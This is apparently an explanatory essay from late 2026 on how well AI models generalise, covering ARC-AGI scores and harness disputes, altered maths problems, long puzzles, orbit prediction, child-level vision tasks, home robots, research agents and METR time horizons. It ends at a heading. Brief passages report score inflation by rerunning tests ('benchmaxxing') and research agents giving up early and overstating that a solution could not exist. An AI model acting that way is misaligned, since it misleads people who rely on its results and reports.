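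In one of these games, the player has to copy a picture by lining up a bucket of paint and dipping it. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had found by its sixth step that one action rotates the bucket and another pours paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook a different game, about combinations of keys, for the arcade game Breakout. Both cases come from 160 recorded games that ARC Prize reviewed in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

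Those percentages don't give the share of games won. They measure how few actions the player needed compared with a person. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model scores 25% for that level. A model that finished every level but took three times as many actions as the person on each one would score about 11% overall. Later levels count for more. Thinking between actions doesn't lower the score, because only actions that change the game count.

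At launch, this formula's human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. People had solved all 135 games without instructions, but a player who needed 15 actions where the second-best player needed 10 would score only 44%. Most people would therefore score below the human baseline of 100%.

### The scores

ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the best models, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5% on it in July 2026. The table gives scores for the other two tests. The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from tests run under the conditions ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models.

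| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 3% | – |
| December 2025 | NVARC (contest winner) | 24% | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – |
| March 2026 | Best model at launch of ARC-AGI-3 | – | 0.5% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | – | 0.43% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | over 90% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7% |
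| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 70.3% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 81.2% |
| December 2026 | Fields Model (contest winner) | 91.25% | – |

The December 2025 scores come from ARC Prize. The scores for Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, those for Sol from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the score for Astra from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize released its latest results on 4 December 2026, and the figures for that month come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

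The contest winners answered a fully private set of puzzles, while the commercial models answered a "semi-private" set, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to the companies' servers to run the test.

Each new version of the ARC-AGI test has brought the best models' scores back down to almost zero. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 did so well on ARC-AGI-1 that ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) said "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". The version of o3 that OpenAI released the next spring scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Scores also started near zero on ARC-AGI-3, and again they soon climbed.

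### How much memory should a model get?

Part of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is due to the harness, the software that controls what information a model receives and retains during a test and what actions it can take. In July 2026 the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so if Sol had worked out on one move that a certain shape was a key, it had to work that out again on the next.

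On 29 July OpenAI objected in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. It had rerun Sol with two settings from its own products. One, called retained reasoning, keeps the model's chain of thought from step to step. The other, compaction, summarises old material when the input grows too long, whereas the official harness cut that material off. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose to 38.3%, from the 13.33% that Zeng and colleagues give for the official harness, and Sol wrote a sixth as much text.

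OpenAI presented this as beating Opus 5's 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, but we can't tell from the two scores which model was ahead. Opus 5 earned its score on the semi-private games, and under the official harness Sol did much worse on those than on the public ones.

Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's complaint. He ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He said general settings that any customer can switch on are fair, as long as testers report them and the cost. He admitted that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies.

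ARC Prize therefore published two results for GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* objects that rival developers can't use this adapter. That is compatible with Chollet's rule, since a setting can be available to all of OpenAI's customers even if Anthropic can't use it.

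ARC Prize also varied Astra's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum, and the cost of the whole test fell from about $48,000 to $26,000 because Astra needed fewer actions. With the adapter, Astra scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at all four levels from medium up. This suggests that Astra scored lower with the Standard harness mostly because it lacked its earlier reasoning, which extra effort could only partly rebuild.

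An advance draft for journalists gave Astra's score as 98.6%, but the published announcement gave 99.9%. According to Live Science, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two doctoral researchers at Stanford, complained that OpenAI's shifting figures were a sign of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under slightly different conditions to find the best score. ARC Prize lists both scores, 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. Reporting the higher one is a mild case of what Reuel and Hardy object to, but it changes the score by 1.3 points, while the choice of harness changes it by 37 points.

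The gap persists in newer models. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter, the first model to do so, and 70.3% with the Standard harness. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, respectively. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the Standard harness.

Whether memory supplied by software counts as the model's own ability depends on what else the software supplies. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had written a custom harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who wrote the harness clearly deserve most of the credit for the 97.1%.

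Schema, a harness built by Zeng and colleagues, is harder to judge. It makes a model write a game's mechanics as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. The model's weights stay the same. Using Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99% on the public games, while Opus 4.8 alone scored about 1.5% on the official test. The 99% is self-reported, and the team used the stronger model to rerun games that scored below 80, keeping the higher score. Schema doesn't contain the solution to any game, but it supplies a method of investigation, and ARC-AGI-3 is partly meant to test whether a model can find such a method itself.

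Retained reasoning supplies much less than that. It gives the model only its own earlier thoughts, without adding any knowledge of the game or method for playing it. People also keep their thoughts between moves, and wiping their memory after each move would be a strange way to measure how fast they learn. So 99.9% seems a fair measure of what Astra can do in these games with its usual memory, but 62.7% is better for comparing it with other companies' models.

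### Training on the test puzzle

The yearly contest has much tighter limits. Entries have to run offline, so they can't use a company's largest models, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists a computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. The target for ARC-AGI-2 was 85%, but the best of 1,455 teams in 2025 reached only 24%. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% in 2026, led by Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model and scored 91.25%. That was also the last year for ARC-AGI-2, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had announced.

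Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and to adaptation at test time. An important form of adaptation is test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on the examples from the puzzle it is about to solve. For the gravity puzzle above, it would work roughly as follows. Three example pairs are too few to train on, so the program makes more. Swapping left and right doesn't affect how things fall, so mirror images bring the number to six. The falling cells' colours don't matter either, so ten recolourings of each pair make 60. Gradient descent then adjusts the network until it turns each "before" into its "after". The network is given the test grid only after this training. For the next puzzle, the program can start again from the original weights.

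Unlike in-context learning, this changes the network's weights. It also relies on human knowledge, because a programmer has to decide which changes to the grids are likely to leave the rule intact.

Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a version with no earlier training. He trains a small transformer from scratch on all the puzzles together, including those it must solve, with their test answers hidden. Each puzzle gets its own list of adjustable numbers that comes to represent its rule, while the rest of the network learns what the puzzles have in common. After an hour and a half of training on one graphics card, the network solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, which won a paper award from ARC Prize in 2025, goes further and trains on a single puzzle.

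The symbolic approach looks for an explicit rule. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a solver with no neural network, which searches for short programs that reproduce the examples. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. Combined with NVARC, the neural network system that won the contest in 2025, it scored 31.53% on the leaderboard.

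Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. According to ARC Prize, the team's June 2026 entry, which won a mid-contest prize, used a fairly small open-source language model that played each game by writing and running Python code. It dropped its oldest messages so that it could keep playing indefinitely. The team found that the model played worse with hand-crafted tools and better when it could improvise. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won the 2026 paper track, instead keep a complete record of what the model saw and did, and let the model search it with code.

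### Adaptation or preparation?

A steep rise in scores could mean that models have become better at learning new things or that their developers have prepared them for this kind of test, and there is evidence for both.

The argument that models had been prepared for these puzzles began with ARC-AGI-2. Models receive the grids as numbers, but some referred to the right colours without being told which number meant which colour. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the foundation's analysis, gives this as a sign that they had trained on ARC data. Models that train on published ARC puzzles have already met the format, though such training isn't cheating and doesn't reveal the hidden answers.

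Opus 5 is the best-studied case on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic developed it after the format became public and hasn't explained the model's jump in score. The Decoder suggests that the company could have trained it on similar games, rewarding exploration and the discovery of rules. Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, provides a way to check. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as Fable 5 and the open model Kimi K3, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of this type, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used.

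Cognizant's small transformer shows how far preparation alone can go. It has 75 million adjustable numbers, and its developers designed it around ARC's grids and trained it from scratch on ARC data. It solves about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, more than the 64% the online volunteers averaged, yet nobody would call it generally intelligent. On ARC-AGI-2, it solves only about 17%.

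Preparation can't be the whole explanation, however. Rules differ from one game to the next, and a player who knows that games often contain keys and doors still has to work out what a particular shape does. Astra finished 96% of levels in fewer actions than the median person ARC Prize had tested, which would be hard to do by trying things at random. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. On ARC-AGI-2, the contest winners solved puzzles that no company's server had received.

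Schema's result points the same way. If Opus 4.8, with some help from Fable 5, could solve nearly all the public games once a harness gave it a memory and a method, then its 1.5% on the official test was not due to an inability to work out the rules. Some of the collapse at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 was probably a failure to keep track of a long game. (Schema's developers could study the public games, so its 99% may flatter the method.)

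The best models of late 2026 can probably work out rules they haven't met, provided the problem comes in a format like those they trained on. There is less evidence about unfamiliar formats, and it is less favourable. The March 2026 scores and the odder Witness game both count against the models. People don't seem to need the same preparation, since ARC Prize's volunteers solved the games the first time they saw them.

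### Why ARC Prize does not call this AGI

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that people might look back on the model as the moment AGI was created. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested and "a meaningful step change", but declined to call it AGI. He pointed out that ARC Prize had said, when it launched ARC-AGI-3, that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

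One reason is that the games, unlike most work outside them, are closed and deterministic. Everything that matters is on the screen, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

Another reason comes from ARC Prize's definition of AGI as a system that could acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. A set of 135 games covers only a small part of that range. The scoring also measures efficiency only by the number of actions. Astra used few actions, but its best run with the Standard harness cost about $26,000, and the score doesn't account for that expense or for the earlier training.

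ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal. The test will focus on tasks that can't be solved with known ideas alone and require inventing new ones. Scores from the first day should be more informative than scores from six months later, because by then developers will have had time to prepare their models for the format.

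## Where do current models still fail to generalise?

The ARC tests keep the same format but change the rule from task to task. Researchers have also looked for failures by altering school maths problems, lengthening well-known puzzles, or testing whether a trained network can use what it learned in a new way. Some of the best-known failures date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have largely overcome them. Researchers found others in 2026, in basic vision and open-ended research.

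### Altered school problems

GSM8K is a set of more than 8,000 school maths problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By 2024 the best models scored about 95% on it, but the questions might have been in their training data. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* by turning 100 of the problems into templates. They filled each template 50 times with new names and numbers, which left the reasoning unchanged, and ran 25 models on the results.

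They also made the problems longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $6 + $25 = $31. A harder version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the hour costs $24. The hardest adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings the cost to $18.

A final set of problems added an irrelevant clause. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

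The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two small open models and two of OpenAI's.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra steps | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The scores reported by Mirzadeh and colleagues make it hard to accept, as a general claim, their conclusion that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning formally. Changing the names and numbers in problems lowered GPT-4o's score by a tenth of a point, and adding two steps lowered o1-preview's by two points. The large drops on longer problems came from smaller models.

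Even the smaller models' losses on new names and numbers may be partly chance, because the original score comes from only 100 questions. A model with a true accuracy of 85% will typically score about 3.6 points above or below that on 100 questions, so Phi-3-mini's loss of 4.3 points is not very surprising. Other researchers raised a similar objection using a different statistical test. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under that test's assumptions, but they don't share those assumptions.

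Adding irrelevant clauses to problems lowered o1-preview's score by almost 19 points, a drop that chance can't explain. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, and the text mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off. School problems seldom contain irrelevant information, so assuming that every number matters usually works. That explains the habit, but a person who understood the question would still have used today's prices.

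So by 2024, changing the names and numbers in a problem hardly affected the best models. Irrelevant clauses probably also cause far fewer errors in current models than in earlier ones. GPT-6 Astra could hardly have solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems if it tended to use every number it was given, relevant or not. This is only indirect evidence, because FrontierMath doesn't deliberately add distracting clauses.

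### Longer puzzles

In June 2025, Apple researchers reported what looked like a firmer limit. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. The solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and eight take 255. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time and began to fail at about eight disks. On all four puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzle was large enough. Near that point, the models also began writing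 shorter chains of thought, although most were well below their length limit. Adding the solution method to the question made no difference.

Shojaee and colleagues inferred that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that some puzzles had no solution and that the test did not distinguish reasoning from the ability to write out a very long answer. Its human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, so the objections need checking, which anyone can do with a little arithmetic.

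Critics are right that some of the river-crossing puzzles were unsolvable. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. For four or more pairs, Shojaee and colleagues used a boat that holds three people. Mathematicians have long known that such a boat can take at most five pairs across, so the scores of zero for six or more pairs result from a flaw in the test. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves, and it typically went wrong after about four.

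The objection about length explains less. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, the word fragments they read and write. If one move takes about 10 tokens, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 and a 13-disk solution about 82,000, so 13 disks would not fit. But the failures began at eight disks, where a solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. According to the comment, though, models have some awareness of their limits and may stop early on purpose, which could account for the shorter chains of thought.

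A better explanation for much of the collapse is that small error rates compound over many moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 255 moves without a mistake 77% of the time, but 1,023 moves only 36% of the time. Its accuracy would fall steeply even though its understanding of the puzzle had not changed. This would also explain why giving the models the method didn't help. The method is in many textbooks, so the models could probably reproduce it already and made their mistakes while carrying it out.

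Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results don't fit that explanation so well. It made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks, but failed before move 50 with 12. The shortest 12-disk solution starts with the same 1,023 moves that solve the 10-disk puzzle, because the top ten disks have to go to the same peg first. A program following the method would have made the same opening moves both times, so the model seems to have been doing something less systematic.

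Later systems can keep much longer chains of exact steps correct, at least when software checks their work. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would have failed if a single step had been wrong. A model that can run code doesn't need to write out 1,023 moves, since a few lines of program will generate them. This avoids the weakness of 2025 but doesn't prove that the model could now write out the moves unaided. For most purposes this hardly matters, since few people could write them out without a mistake either.

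### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict its training data almost perfectly and still miss the principle behind it. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses and could predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained those paths with his law of gravity, which also applied to problems that Kepler's ellipses didn't cover. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a transformer trained to predict planets' positions would also learn Newton's law.

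A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position in 10 million simulated solar systems, each represented as a list of positions over time. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions, even for solar systems it had never seen.

In Newton's theory, a planet's future depends only on its present state, which means the mass, position and velocity of both the planet and the sun. A network that had learned the theory should therefore rely on this state when it takes on a new task. In other words, it should have an inductive bias towards Newton's physics. Vafa and colleagues tested for this bias.

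1. They invented 100 simple formulas that turn a state into a single number. For each formula they made a small training set of 100 examples, taken from points on different orbits.
2. They trained 100 copies of the network further, one on each set, so that every copy learned its own formula from few examples.
3. Each copy then predicted the numbers for the same collection of new orbits.
4. They checked which orbits got similar predictions. Two planets in nearly the same state should get nearly the same number from any copy, because every formula depends only on the state.
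5. They compared the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model that received the state directly and learned from the same examples.

The network did badly. It often gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in similar ones.

The next test used a quantity that physicists care about. By Newton's law, the force F between a sun of mass m₁ and a planet of mass m₂ at distance r is:

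F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on examples of the correct force and collected its predictions for other orbits. They then ran a program that searches for a short formula to fit the predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which leaves out distance. When the same program worked from the oracle's predictions, it recovered Newton's law all five times.

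The comparison is uneven because the oracle received the planet's mass, while the network couldn't infer it from the positions. When a planet is much lighter than its sun, its path hardly depends on its own mass, just as a heavy ball and a light one fall at the same speed. To reduce this problem, Vafa and colleagues gave the network two correct force values from each test orbit, and repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motion does reveal both masses. The recovered formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong. It falls with distance, but too fast, and it ignores the second mass.

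Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn only as much about the board as their training task requires. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed a legal next move. When Vafa and colleagues trained one further to draw the whole board, it often drew the wrong board, but one that allowed exactly the same legal moves. Othello training still helped a transformer judge which colour had more pieces. It was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch.

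The orbit network was small and trained only on coordinates, so it doesn't represent the best language models, which are trained on text that includes physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three of those models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave the model 450 positions and the force at 10 of them, and it had to predict the force at the others. The prompt included the fact that the data came from a planet orbiting the sun, but not that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The test was done in mid-2025, and the task resembles the ARC puzzles, which models have since become much better at solving. Without a new test, I would not expect the result to hold for a model such as GPT-6 Astra.

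The experiment with the purpose-built network is more informative about deep learning in general. It shows that a network trained by gradient descent can predict very accurately without finding the simplest explanation, even with 10 million examples. The network's design may be part of the reason. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that did recover Newton's law of gravity from orbits, after its designers built his laws of motion into it.

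### Seeing what a child sees

Models that take pictures as well as text can answer university-level questions about diagrams but still fail at tasks from children's activity books. In January 2026, Chen, Xie and colleagues collected 388 such tasks in *BabyVision*. Some involve matching an object to its shadow or finding two identical patterns. Others involve following one line through a tangle or counting the blocks in a stack. The tasks require very little language or knowledge.

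The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that adults scored 94.1% on such tasks, while the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. In a pilot study, Gemini was about 20% behind six-year-olds. On counting blocks, no model scored above 20.5%, while adults answered every question correctly.

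Gemini's scores show that, as with chess, a model can be strong in one ability and weak in another, even when the two go together in people. It scored 92.8% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images from 30 subjects, but only 14.7% on BabyVision's tasks that involve finding two identical figures. Adults also found these tasks comparatively hard, so "toddler task" somewhat understates their difficulty, but adults still scored 80%.

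Chen, Xie and colleagues think that the models rely on language to compensate for weak vision. A model that describes a tangle of lines in words loses information it needs, because a short description can't capture which line goes where at each crossing. People trace the line with a finger. To test whether drawing would help, the team had image and video generators mark their answers on 280 of the pictures. The generators did better on tasks such as tracing lines and spotting small differences, though they were unreliable overall. This is consistent with the idea that some of the difficulty comes from turning a picture into words.

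All of these models date from late 2025, and several newer generations have come out since. High scores on ARC puzzles don't show that the weakness has gone, because the language models receive those grids as numbers rather than images. Current models need to be tested on pictures of this kind.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

A robot that works in one kitchen may fail in another with different drawer handles and lighting. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence tested this with its model π0.5 by having robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data.

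The robots could put dishes in a sink or laundry in a basket, but not reliably. They improved as the training data covered more places. With data from about 100 places, they did roughly as well as robots whose training had included the test homes. This suggests that much of the difficulty was a lack of varied data. They still sometimes failed, for example with unfamiliar drawer handles or when a robot's own arm blocked its view of a spill. The results show that a robot can generalise to a new home to some extent without any change to the basic method. They date from spring 2025, so robots at the end of 2026 may no longer have the same limits.

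### Open-ended research

Mathematics gives a model a clear target, since a proof is either valid or not. Much other research has no such target, so a researcher has to decide which ideas deserve a serious test, what evidence would settle the question, and when to give up and start again.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so that the findings could not be looked up online. They gave each question to an AI agent, a model that can use a computer and work on its own for long periods. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would grade conference submissions.

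The agent in both main runs was Claude Opus 4.8. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own reasoning, and separate credit for experiments. One question was about the characters, or "personas", that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training examples.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faults in rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. This part went better than forecast, as most of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

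The graders rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the data paper a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. They thought the agents' opening ideas were reasonable and close to their own. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial sets of examples and dropped them as soon as a result was disappointing. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other considered six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours and then argued that the detector it had been looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called that reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy.

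The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, and their own review tool never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the faults that human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never tried a different approach. Both agents stopped with more than half of their reasoning budget unused.

Two papers are a very small sample, and there are other reasons for caution:

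- The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question.
- The original authors had spent months on their research and used far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents didn't use up what they had, and that the main complaints were about judgement.
- Some of the organisers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They disclose this, and published the reviews and most of the records so that others can check.
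- The software around the agent may have held it back. To test this, they gave the data question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. It found a real set of suitable data, which Opus 4.8 had mostly done without, but otherwise failed in similar ways. It spent its whole reasoning budget in just over two days.

Other AI-written papers have passed peer review, including one at a workshop of a major conference in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues object that reviewers are overworked and inconsistent, and that a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

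Models can do research, as the autumn's mathematical results make clear. But the rejections show that, in the summer of 2026, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not carry their skill at well-defined tasks over to two questions where they had to choose the target themselves. This is probably because developers can easily train a model on tasks that a program can mark, and nobody has a program that marks good scientific judgement. The agents failed to follow instructions for a simpler reason. As a project grew, they had to summarise earlier material to make room, and they stopped applying rules they had acknowledged on the first day.

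### Half the time, or four times in five

A model that can do a task may not do it every time. METR, a research organisation, measures this by timing skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and recording how often an AI agent completes each one. It then fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also reports an 80% time horizon.

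In late 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take humans 4 hours 49 minutes, but an 80% chance only on tasks that take them 27 minutes. The longer estimate is very uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from under two hours to more than twenty. Newer models can complete longer tasks, but the ratio between the two lengths suggests how much shorter tasks must be for a model to succeed more reliably.

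Some gap is inevitable. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of ruining its work in every minute. If it completes tasks of length T half the time, its success rate at length t is:

success rate = 0.5^(t/T)

This gives 80% when t is about 0.32 × T. With T at 289 minutes, the 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes, more than three times what METR found. So accidents that build up over time can't explain all of Opus 4.5's failures. It must have failed a fair number of short tasks while completing some very long ones, so a task's length was a poor guide to how difficult it was for the model. The same unevenness appears between university exams and children's puzzles.

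The 80% figure is usually more useful to anyone who relies on such an agent, but even 80% is low. An agent that gets each part of a five-part job right 80% of the time completes the whole job about 33% of the time. At 50% for each part, it succeeds about 3% of the time. A person can catch the errors if the agent reports them, but Kirgis and colleagues found in their earlier tests that models remain poor at detecting their own failures, even as their accuracy has risen.

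### Which failures remain

The causes in this table are partly judgements, since only a few of the experiments changed one factor at a time.

| Failure | Still present? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers in school problems | Almost gone from the best models by 2024 | Data: some models had probably met the original problems |
| Irrelevant clauses | Clear in o1-preview (2024); probably much rarer now | Data: school problems seldom include spare information |
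| Collapse on long puzzles | Clear in Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025); models that can run code can avoid it | Memory: keeping exact track of hundreds of steps |
| Accurate orbits without Newton's law | Present in a small purpose-built transformer (2025); unsettled for current language models | Design: the network learned only what its training task required |
| Basic visual tasks | Present in Gemini 3 Pro Preview (January 2026); newer models need testing | Perception, made worse by describing pictures in words |
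| Household tasks in new homes | Present in π0.5 (April 2025), but smaller with more varied training | Data, and perception when the view is blocked |
| Open-ended research | Present in Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol (summer 2026) | Data: little training on tasks without a clear target; also memory over several days |
| Unreliability on short tasks | Present in Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | Probably data: training covers some kinds of task much better than others |

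## How closely do trained networks resemble brains?

When models fail at something people find easy, it may be because they work differently from brains. Deep learning copied only part of the brain's design, but training could still have led networks to some of the same solutions.

Networks can resemble brains in what they represent, meaning the patterns of activity that a picture or a sentence sets off, and in how they learn, meaning the process that determines which connections change. One kind of resemblance doesn't guarantee the other, since different learning rules can produce similar activity. If resemblance matters for general intelligence, we would expect more brain-like networks to be more capable.

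### Predicting a brain cell from a network

Nobody knows which unit in a network, if any, corresponds to a given brain cell. Researchers therefore check whether a weighted sum of many units can predict what the cell does. For vision, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Show a monkey many pictures and record how strongly a cell responds to each. With people, researchers usually use an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in small cubes of brain called voxels. Each voxel contains a very large number of cells.
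2. Put the same pictures through a trained network and record the activity of every unit in one layer.
3. Use most of the pictures to fit a linear map. This is a weight for each unit plus a constant, chosen so that the weighted sum comes close to the recorded responses. The network itself does not change.
4. Apply the map to the remaining pictures and compare its predictions with the real responses.
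5. Repeat this for every layer and keep the best result.

When a layer has more units than there are pictures, some set of weights will fit the training pictures perfectly by accident. To prevent this, Yu, Ma and colleagues first reduced the activity for each picture to 300 numbers, then used ridge regression, which penalises large weights (*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, 2026).

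A common score is the share of the variation in the responses that the map explains:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the map ÷ squared error of always guessing the average)

Suppose a cell fires 10, 20, 30 and 40 times for four test pictures, and averaged 25 for the training pictures. Guessing 25 each time gives squared errors of 225 + 25 + 25 + 225 = 500. If the map predicts 20, 20, 30 and 30, the squared errors are 100 + 0 + 0 + 100 = 200, so R² is 1 − 200/500 = 0.6.

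Even a perfect model couldn't score 1, because a cell's response to the same picture varies a little from one showing to the next. Researchers use repeated showings to estimate the highest possible score, called the noise ceiling. If the ceiling is 0.8, a score of 0.6 counts as 75% of the possible score.

Fitting a map takes many pictures or sentences per person. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) had too few, so it used representational similarity analysis instead. This method lists how similar the brain's responses are for each pair of items, does the same for the network, and compares the two lists.

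### Better at naming objects, worse at matching the brain

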